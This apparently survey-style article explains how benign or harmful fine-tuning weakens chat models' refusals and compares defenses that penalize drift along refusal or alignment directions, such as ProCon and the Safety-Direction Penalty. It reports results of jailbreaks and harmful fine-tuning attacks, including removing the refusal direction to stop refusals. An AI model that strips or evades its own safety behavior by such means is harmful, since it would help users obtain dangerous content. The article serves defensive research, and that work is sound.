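# Constraining fine-tuning along refusal and alignment directions to preserve safety

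## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and what can be held in place

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, can weaken those refusals even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. Methods that constrain fine-tuning along refusal and alignment directions aim to keep the model's safety behavior intact. Researchers look for directions associated with refusal, either in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request or in its weights, and limit how far fine-tuning can move the model along or away from them.

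A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This objective does not reward refusing harmful requests, so developers add safety training, also called alignment, to produce an aligned model. They mostly use instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers steer the training.

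Fine-tuning then continues from the aligned weights θ. Given prompts and the answers the user wants, the training algorithm looks for a change Δθ that makes those answers more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_i \log p(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

If the dataset holds only math problems, the sum has no term for harmful requests, and so no term that protects refusals.

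Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Most of the methods in this field work with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that takes less compute, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that an input x produces W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged, and adding BA into W₀ after training lets the model run as fast as it did before. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 16, the number of trainable parameters falls from about 16.8 million to 131,072. LoRA is also convenient for defenders, because the whole change to a layer is contained in the low-rank product BA, which they can inspect or trim.

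### The evidence that refusals erode

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful instructions, gave them to models before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Fine-tuning on data that include examples of compliance with harmful requests is called harmful fine-tuning.

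Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage, but it still made the models more harmful. One pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained no toxic content and only taught the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, yet ten passes over them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Filtering the training data therefore cannot fully solve the problem, which is a large part of the reason to constrain the training itself.

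The problem has persisted in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a test request for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples, its answer opens with "1. Plan the heist", but after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it still refuses. Across the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, while math and medical questions mostly left it intact, except in OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did, and the resulting models complied with 41%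 to 84% of harmful requests.

It is less clear why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting, or a tension between being helpful and being harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the usual questions but with answers the model had written itself. Harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers, so the novelty of the content or format seems to matter more than updating the weights in itself.

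### Reading the scores

Researchers studying harmful fine-tuning usually mix harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. The poison ratio is the harmful examples' share of the mixture, and at zero the fine-tuning is benign. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in which harmfulness rose with the poison ratio while accuracy on the intended task barely changed, so a customer who checked only task accuracy would not notice the added harmfulness.

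The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}[\text{Judge}(\text{answer to }x)=\text{unsafe}]$$

where H is the set of harmful requests and the judge is usually another language model. Despite the name, the "attack" in fine-tuning studies is often just the plain request. A harmful score is a judge's rating of the answers, which some papers give as a percentage of unsafe answers and others as an average from 1 to 5. The labels overlap and the thresholds differ. *DataShield* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as a success at a score of 4, where Qi and colleagues required a 5, and Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, skip the threshold and average the scores.

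| Work | Name of the measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | harmfulness rate | share of answers that GPT-4 scores 5 out of 5 |
| *DataShield* | attack success rate | share of answers that GPT-4o scores 4 or 5 |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | harmfulness score | average score from 1 to 5, by GPT-4o-mini |
| Huang and colleagues | harmful score | share of answers that a moderation model flags |
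| Cao and colleagues | harmful compliance | share of answers that a Qwen judge labels as compliance |

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend mostly on the choice of judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 150 cases, each with a harmful request in a less common language, and got success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

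Fine-tuning can also make safety harder to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety questions with a single letter, which the judge Llama Guard often marked as unsafe. They also found that a Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. For one Qwen model, GSM8K training cut the share of unsafe answers from 27.0% to 8.5%, so benign fine-tuning does not always worsen the measured score.

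Even studies of the same model and dataset can reach opposite findings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, but in Cao and colleagues' runs, the same model trained on the same data never complied with more than 1.4% of harmful requests. Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues got harmfulness of 0.73 or 0.82 when they changed only the random seed. The starting models also differ, since some groups use a chat model that Meta has already aligned and others align a base model themselves.

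Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly. They discuss prompt-based attacks, but the same conditions apply to fine-tuning, and figures from two different fine-tuning papers rarely meet them. The comparisons worth trusting are between a defended and an undefended model in the same paper, scored by the same judge and preferably run with several seeds.

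### Directions in activations and directions in weights

As a language model reads a request, it keeps a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand long, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list. This list is the token's hidden state at that layer; "activation" is the more general word for such computed values. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states that 128 harmful instructions produced, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

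$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x^{(l)}(t)$$

Here x⁽ˡ⁾(t) is the hidden state at layer l, read at one of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer. The vector r⁽ˡ⁾ is the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues added it to the hidden states, models refused harmless requests; one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, citing possible danger. When they removed it, models stopped refusing harmful requests. This worked in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. A set of directions that together govern refusal forms a refusal subspace.

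Cao and colleagues give some reason to focus on hidden states. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the aligned model's hidden states, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer, the hidden states for harmful requests had shifted toward those for harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two groups, relative to their spread, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. The gap tended to be smaller in models whose compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave the model able to distinguish harmful requests but weaken the link between distinguishing them and refusing them. The correlation does not establish whether the shift causes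 the compliance.

The alignment direction comes from a different subtraction. For each weight matrix, one takes the aligned model's version and subtracts the base model's:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

V records everything that alignment training changed, instruction-following included, and computing it requires both sets of weights.

Refusal directions and alignment directions lie in different spaces, despite the shared name. A refusal direction is a vector in the space of activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular input. An alignment direction lies in the space of weights and is the same for every input. A weight change ΔW affects the hidden states only through an input x, as the product ΔWx, so holding one direction fixed does not automatically fix the other.

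A method needs an anchor, which is a direction or subspace measured before fine-tuning and then protected. It also needs a way to compute how much of a change lies along the anchor, which is called projection. Suppose a hidden state is h = (3, 4) and a unit direction is r = (1, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the part of h along r is 3. If fine-tuning moves h to (3, 9), the part along r is still 3, so a method that guards only r would detect no drift, meaning change relative to the model before fine-tuning. A shorter move from (3, 4) to (1, 4) would reduce the part along r to 1.

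Four more tools recur in the methods:

- The orthogonal complement of a direction or subspace is the set of all vectors at right angles to it. In the example, the remainder (0, 4) lies there.
- The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it maps to zero. If an update ΔW maps the activations behind a model's safe answers to zero, the layer's outputs on them do not change.
- Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by strength. Keeping the strongest few turns a large matrix such as V into a compact subspace.
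- Fisher information measures how sharply the model's outputs change as its weights move in a given direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use it to approximate the safety lost to a small weight change as ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F is the Fisher matrix over safety data.

### Where a constraint can act, and who must apply it

Providers usually don't repair a model by rerunning the full safety training after every fine-tuning job. According to Huang and colleagues, this costs too much and may undo the changes the customer paid for. The alternatives act at three points.

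A developer can harden the model during safety training, before anyone fine-tunes it. Vaccine, an early example, trains the model to withstand small disturbances. The aim is to limit harmful embedding drift, which is the shift of hidden states on safety data after harmful fine-tuning. The developer doesn't need to control the fine-tuning, but must prepare for it without knowing the data or training settings.

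A constraint can also act during fine-tuning, as an added penalty or a limit on each update. For example, after observing that the refusal direction drifts during training, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) penalize movement along it in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. Whoever runs the training has to add the constraint, and on a commercial fine-tuning service that is the provider. Users upload data and choose little else. In their 2023 experiments with OpenAI's service, Qi and colleagues could change only the number of passes over the data.

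The last opportunity comes after training, when whoever holds the weights can edit them before release. Safe LoRA projects LoRA updates onto the alignment direction wherever they deviate too far from it. It needs no training data, only the weights of the base and aligned models. *Antibody* (2026) says this stage gives a provider more control over the models it releases, since defenses at the other stages may work only under certain training settings.

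When a model's weights are openly released, whoever downloads them controls the fine-tuning and keeps the result, so the developer can only act before release. A company adapting the model in good faith may well add a constraint during or after training, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can leave it out.

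## Penalizing movement along the refusal direction in hidden states

The most direct way to protect a refusal direction is to measure it before fine-tuning and add a penalty to the training loss whenever hidden states move along it. Du and colleagues based ProCon (projection constraint) on this idea in September 2025. ProCon adds one term to the loss and does not change the model's architecture.

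### How ProCon works

Before designing the penalty, Du and colleagues tracked the refusal direction through ordinary fine-tuning. They took three chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion), and trained each with LoRA for ten epochs, or passes over the data. The data combined 6,659 step-by-step solutions from a reasoning dataset called UltraInteract with 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. At several checkpoints they measured the refusal direction again at each layer and compared it with the original by the cosine of the angle between the two:

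$$\cos\theta^{(l)}=\frac{r^{(l)}_{\text{original}}\cdot r^{(l)}_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\|r^{(l)}_{\text{original}}\|\,\|r^{(l)}_{\text{fine-tuned}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the refusal direction has not turned, and a cosine of 0 means it is now perpendicular to its original orientation. The direction drifted in every model, fastest in the first epoch, probably because the loss is high when training begins and the first weight updates are therefore large. In the Llama models, the drift was larger in layers closer to the output. In Qwen2, the middle layers drifted most, though the late layers also drifted strongly.

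Du and colleagues described the link between this drift and the lost refusals as a guess, and they designed ProCon to test it. The method has three steps:

1. Before training, compute the refusal direction r at every layer from malicious and benign instructions, and scale it to length 1. It stays fixed from then on.
2. Run the original model over the training data. For every token of every target answer, record the starting projection z₀ = r · x, where x is the token's hidden state.
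3. During training, compute the same projection z in the current model and add its distance from z₀ to the loss.

Summed over all layers l and answer tokens j, and averaged over the training examples, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|z^{(l)}_{j}-z^{(l)}_{0,j}\right|\right]$$

where the first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and α sets the strength of the penalty.

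ProCon penalizes changes in projections onto the old refusal direction, whereas Du and colleagues tracked the cosine between the old direction and the new one. Suppose the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless hidden state starts as (2, 0), and fine-tuning turns it into (2, 2). The part along the old direction is still 2, so the penalty adds nothing, yet the direction has turned by 45 degrees. ProCon also applies its penalty to the answers in the training data, whereas the refusal direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless instructions. Holding the projections steady therefore doesn't guarantee that the direction stays the same. In practice it mostly helped, and with ProCon the cosines stayed closer to 1 in all three models, most clearly in the deeper layers.

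With the penalty weight α at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, the models kept their task gains but recovered only part of their safety. Raising α to 1 or 2 made them safer, but they learned less, presumably because hidden states have to move for the model to learn anything. Because the drift occurs early, Du and colleagues apply the strong penalty only during an initial warm-up, then remove it completely and run the usual ten epochs. Four warm-up epochs were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed about sixteen, which makes its training run more than twice as long as an ordinary one. The extra epochs don't explain the benefit, since ordinary fine-tuning for the same total number of epochs made the models less safe without improving their task scores. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up brought small and inconsistent changes.

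Finally, Du and colleagues add 1,000 safety-oriented examples to the data, because benign instructions tend to lie on one side of the refusal direction and a penalty computed on them captures little of what happens on the other side. The Fisher information along r contains a factor that depends on where the hidden states fall, and they argue that this factor becomes small when the data are narrow, which weakens the constraint. They present this argument more as an inspiration than a proof. With the added examples, the models needed about half as many warm-up epochs.

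### What ProCon achieved on three models

Du and colleagues tested each model on six sets of harmful requests. Two sets, from the AdvBench and CatQA benchmarks, contain plain requests. The other four put requests inside jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no expression from a list of harmless ones. The attack success rates below are averages over the six sets.

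| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.18% | 71.30% | 69.09% |
| Constant penalty | 28.82% | 62.70% | 36.27% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.49% | 37.88% | 33.52% |
| 1,000 safety examples, no penalty | 35.27% | – | – |
| Safety examples and constant penalty | 17.00% | 12.49% | 21.15% |
| Safety examples and early penalty | 12.88% | 9.15% | 17.58% |

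The penalty had little effect on task accuracy. Llama 2 answered 41.6% of 500 held-out reasoning questions correctly before fine-tuning, 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 66.2% and 67.0% in the ProCon runs.

For Llama 2, the most informative comparison is with safety data alone, which anyone can add without changing the training algorithm. It reduced average attack success to 35.27%, slightly worse than the constant penalty. On plain AdvBench requests, safety data alone reduced attack success to 4.55%, while the early penalty alone reduced it only to 13.64%. The early penalty did better on SAP30, a jailbreak that embeds the request in a role-play, with 7.27% attack success compared with 69.09% for safety data alone. Combining the two gave 2.73% on AdvBench and zero on SAP30. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly against jailbreaks, while a modest amount of safety data handles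 most plain requests. PAIR, an automatic attack that tailors a prompt to each request, still succeeded 48% of the time against the full method, compared with 32% against the original model.

Adding the safety examples improved the phrase-matching result from 20.49% to 12.88%, but it did not improve GPT-4o's ratings of how harmful the answers were. On GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, the early penalty alone lowered Llama 2's average from 3.33 to 1.39, and adding the safety examples left it at 1.44.

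The evidence for the penalty is weaker on Llama 3. The constant version lowered attack success by less than nine points overall, and on two of the four jailbreaks, attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defense (88% against 80% on AutoDAN, and 80% against 76% on PAIR, with 50 cases each). The early penalty helped much more, but the largest drop came with the safety examples. Du and colleagues reran several rival defenses in the same setup, but they report no run of Llama 3 or Qwen2 with safety data alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the 9.15% and 17.58% results.

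They also tried harmful fine-tuning on Llama 2 by adding 100 examples that comply with malicious instructions, a poison ratio of about 0.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning then led to an attack success rate of 67.06%. The constant penalty lowered it only to 55.97%, and the average harmfulness rating fell only slightly, from 3.76 to 3.63. The early penalty lowered the attack success rate to 39.82%, safety data alone to 46.43%, and the two together to 15.21%.

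How ProCon sets its reference values may explain why the constant penalty does so little against poisoned data. For a harmful example, the reference values are the projections the original model produces when run over the attacker's compliant answer. Keeping the projections at those values does not push the model toward refusing, and the ordinary loss keeps making the compliant answer more probable.

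Du and colleagues also tested penalizing only the last layer. Attack success on Llama 2 fell to 48.33%, compared with 28.82% when they penalized all layers. On Qwen2 the figures were 46.09% and 36.27%, and on Llama 3 the last-layer penalty made almost no difference. Each layer builds on the ones before it, so much of the drift has already happened by the last layer.

### Choosing layers with the Safety-Direction Penalty

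Penalizing every layer is simple, but it restricts layers that may have little to do with refusal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried to find the layers that matter. They studied models that become less safe after training on harmless reasoning data. Their main data were 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a collection of math, code and general reasoning problems whose answers begin with a long thinking trace.

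Their safety direction is closely related to the refusal direction, which comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. They paired each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with a refusal and with a compliant answer, then averaged the difference between the hidden states at the end of the two conversations. This separates the choice between refusing and complying from the harmfulness of the request. But they used the same refusal text every time, so the direction may partly reflect that wording.

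At each layer they define the displacement as the part of the change in the hidden state h that lies along the safety direction S, and they penalize its square:

$$d_\ell=(h_{\ell,\text{fine-tuned}}-h_{\ell,\text{original}})\cdot S_\ell,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2}$$

Here M is the set of penalized layers, |M| is its size, and the weight γ is 0.5. To compute the displacement, each training step runs the same example twice, once with the LoRA matrices switched on and once with them off. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised training time from about one GPU-hour to four.

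Suppose that a projection falls from 3.0 to 1.8, a change of 1.2. With α = 0.1, ProCon adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 to the loss for that token and layer. The squared penalty, if it covers only this layer, adds 0.5 × 1.2² = 0.72. ProCon's pressure to reverse the change stays at 0.1 however far the projection has moved. The squared penalty's pressure is 1.2 at this distance and shrinks as the projection returns, so the squared penalty resists large displacements and tolerates small ones.

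The two totals don't show which penalty is stronger, though, because ProCon's formula sums over every layer and every answer token, while the Safety-Direction Penalty averages over a few layers. For a 100-token answer in a 32-layer model, ProCon sums 3,200 terms. Both penalties are also symmetric, so a rise from 3.0 to 4.2 would be penalized as much as an equal fall, even though the rise moves the model toward refusal. Both methods keep the model near its original behavior, and neither rewards it for becoming safer.

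To choose the layers, Zhu and colleagues compared how much fine-tuning changed each layer's hidden states on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of hidden states, with 1 for a perfect match. They divided one distance by the other:

$$\text{ratio}_\ell=\frac{1-\text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmful})}{1-\text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmless})}$$

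A ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26, reaching 2.27 at layer 23. In Qwen2.5-7B, it peaked in layers 15 to 19, at up to 1.50. Some early layers also had high ratios, but their hidden states had hardly changed, so the authors treated those ratios as noise.

Linear classifiers gave some support to this choice. After fine-tuning, a classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy. Another classifier was trained to predict whether the model would refuse. Before fine-tuning, it did better in the chosen layers than always guessing the more common outcome, but after fine-tuning it did no better than that. It had little room to do better even before fine-tuning, because the original 3B model refused about 91% of the harmful prompts.

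### Recovery in two models, by different routes

The main test was HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful prompts. Zhu and colleagues report the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or higher out of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. With the penalty, the share was 10.0% for the 3B model and 11.3% for the 7B model.

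Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was somewhat lower with the penalty. The original 3B model scored 29.7%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25.9% with the penalty. The 7B scores were 33.3%, 35.7% and 31.3%, so the penalty removed the gain from fine-tuning. With 448 questions and a single run, sampling error alone is about two percentage points per score, so these drops could be partly chance. GPQA is also a poor gauge for the 3B model, because guessing among four options would score 25%. On competition math, the 7B model did as well or better with the penalty, though those scores varied a lot between runs.

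The penalty addresses a loss of safety in models whose reasoning holds up, which Zhu and colleagues found only in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B trained on AM-DeepSeek. After training on data from the same source, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B. Two training runs of Qwen2.5-14B also did not reduce its safety. Training the 3B Qwen model on a different math dataset raised its share of harmful answers slightly, to 12.7%, but lowered its reasoning scores. Zhu and colleagues did not apply the penalty in any of these other cases, so its effect outside the two Qwen models is unknown.

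Even in those two models, the recovery came about differently. Ordinary fine-tuning taught both to write thinking traces, and most of the harm came from answers that had one. The 7B model produced a trace for 60% of the HEx-PHI prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, but for only 18% with the penalty, mostly refusing straight away instead. The penalty made traces rarer but did not make the answers that had them safer. Of those answers, 42% were harmful, about the same as the 39% after ordinary fine-tuning.

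With the penalty, the 3B model instead wrote a thinking trace for every prompt, up from 46%, and the harmful share of answers with a trace fell from 42% to 10%. But in 181 of its 300 answers, the reasoning repeated itself until it ended in a refusal or was cut off. All 181 count as refusals, although the reasoning in 56 of them included some harmful content. The 10% figure probably makes the model look safer than it is, because the judge read only what came after the thinking trace.

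### Drift in the layers without a penalty

At 3B, Zhu and colleagues first penalized layers 20 to 26, where the CKA ratio peaked. Displacement in those layers fell to nearly zero, but the model was hardly any safer, and the later layers drifted about as much as under ordinary fine-tuning. They call this displacement compensation. When they widened the penalty to layers 19 to 32, where every ratio was above 1, safety recovered.

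| Penalized layers (3B) | Mean displacement, layers 20–26 | Mean displacement, layers 27–35 | Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.013 | −2.805 | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 20–21 | −0.937 | −5.374 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 20–26 | +0.088 | −3.006 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 19–32 | +0.038 | +0.159 | 10.0% | 69.6% |

Negative displacement means movement away from refusal. Displacements of opposite sign cancel in the averages. For example, ordinary fine-tuning moved layers 27 to 31 toward refusal and layers 32 to 35 away from it, with layers 34 and 35 each moving by more than 16. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, on which the original model scored 69.1%.

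In the 7B model, ordinary fine-tuning moved all the selected layers away from refusal, by 7.08 on average. A penalty on layers 15 to 19 almost eliminated the displacement there and also reduced it in layers 20 to 24, from −15.91 to −0.09. The drift in the later layers seems to have followed from the drift in the earlier ones, whereas in the 3B model much of it arose separately.

The penalty uses only reasoning examples, but its purpose is to protect behavior on harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues measured the displacements on HEx-PHI prompts, which were not used in training, and still found them close to zero in the penalized layers. This is better evidence that the constraint carries over to harmful requests than their argument that LoRA makes the same weight change for every input. That argument isn't enough by itself, because the effect of a weight change on a hidden state depends on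 the input.

In the 7B model, harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 19.3% when the penalty was extended to layers 15 to 23. Most of the added layers had ratios below 1, meaning they changed more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. The authors take this as support for their cutoff and point to layer 24, the first layer without a penalty, where displacement grew from −2.66 to −5.90. But layer 24 moved much further under ordinary fine-tuning, by −19.30. In the last three layers, the wider penalty cut the average displacement by more than half, from −104.35 to −47.26. The less safe model therefore drifted less along the safety direction in nearly every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that displacement drives the loss of safety.

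The results across penalty weights are another reason for caution. In the 3B model, weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 gave harmful response rates of 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%, respectively. The weakest penalty had the lowest rate, and the rates show no clear trend as the weight increases. Repeated judging moved the scores by about half a point, which is too little to explain the differences. Zhu and colleagues used one training seed, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

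### Whether less drift causes the added safety

ProCon reduced both drift and attack success. This could be because drift causes the loss of refusals, or because the penalty made fine-tuning change the model less overall. Testing a penalty of equal strength along a random direction would help separate the two explanations, but neither Du and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report such a run.

Zhu and colleagues report a correlation across prompts between displacement and the change in harmfulness (0.475 at 3B and 0.277 at 7B), which disappears with the penalty. The positive sign is puzzling because they count movement away from refusal as negative. Unless they reversed one of the scales, the correlation would mean that harmfulness increases with movement toward refusal.

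*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that drift is not a reliable guide. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 stored examples at each stage, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 benign requests with helpful answers. The model learned either to give the stored answers (supervised replay) or to match the original model's output scores on the same examples (distillation). Neither method penalizes movement along the refusal direction. The table shows results after the third task, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

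| Model and training | Cosine with original refusal direction | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3, tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
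| Llama 3, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and supervised replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same angle. But the model trained on the tasks alone answered about 70% of the harmful requests, while the one trained with supervised replay answered 1% and also refused two thirds of the harmless requests in the test. Distillation kept the direction nearly intact, but it also preserved most of the original model's compliance with harmful requests. An anchor can only preserve the safety a model already has, and this version of Mistral was never very safe.

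Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each fine-tuned model's own refusal direction from its hidden states to see whether refusals still depended on it. In Llama 3, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. The replayed model had evidently come to refuse through some other mechanism.

Drift can also fall as a by-product of a defense that works in another way. Distillation only matches output scores, yet in both models it kept the refusal direction closer to the original and attack success lower than training on the tasks alone did. When drift and attack success fall together, as they do with ProCon, that is therefore weak evidence that reducing drift lowered attack success. SafeHold, introduced in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect coding models during harmful fine-tuning, and it also doesn't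 penalize movement along the refusal direction. It keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's on eight fixed safety prompts and trains the model on complete refusals. It lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning.

Still, the refusal direction does affect behavior. When Tian and colleagues pushed the hidden states of an aligned coding model away from refusal at one layer, the attack success rate on 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes editing a fine-tuned model's weights to amplify the signal along the original model's refusal direction, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. A Gemma 2 model trained on finance data answered 21% of plain harmful requests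 before the edit and none after it, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The edit did less for a Llama 2 model trained on finance data, whose results on two of the six attack tests didn't change.

Two details of that work support ProCon's design. In a Llama 2 model trained on medical data, amplifying the original refusal direction cut the success of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, from 31% to 4%. Amplifying the direction measured after fine-tuning cut it only to 25%. The original direction therefore remains useful after fine-tuning, which a method with a fixed anchor requires. Chhabra and colleagues also found that the layer they edited contributed about a quarter less along the refusal direction than it did in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from earlier layers rather than that layer's own weights, which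 fits ProCon's better results when it penalizes all layers. But amplifying a refusal signal would probably make any model refuse more, so the repair doesn't prove that losing the signal caused the damage.

Experiments that copy hidden states between models have a similar limitation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares an aligned model with a copy fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. In the copy, the signal for refusing still grows through the layers, but the signal for complying grows earlier and ends up stronger. Replacing the copy's final-layer hidden state with the aligned model's restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This recovery is nearly guaranteed, because the final hidden state almost directly determines the next token. The experiment also replaces the whole state, so it doesn't isolate the part along the refusal direction.

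Movement along the refusal direction probably contributes to the loss of safety in some models, and penalizing it can help. But the amount of drift is a poor substitute for testing whether the model refuses. One reason may be that drift is measured along a single direction when refusal depends on several, which is why *RefusalGuard* penalizes changes within a refusal subspace.

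## Protecting several refusal directions or a direction taken from training history

A penalty on one refusal direction is adequate only if most of what needs protecting lies along that direction. Two groups reported in 2025 that several directions influence refusal. RefusalGuard, published in May 2026, extends the penalty to a refusal subspace. A proposal from June 2026 instead takes its direction from the stages of the model's training.

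### One strong direction and several weaker ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what safety training changes inside a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, to refuse a collection of jailbreaks. At each layer they then fitted a linear map that predicts the hidden state after this training, x′, from the hidden state before it, x:

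$$x' \approx Wx + b$$

If the training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the change. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in W − I by strength.

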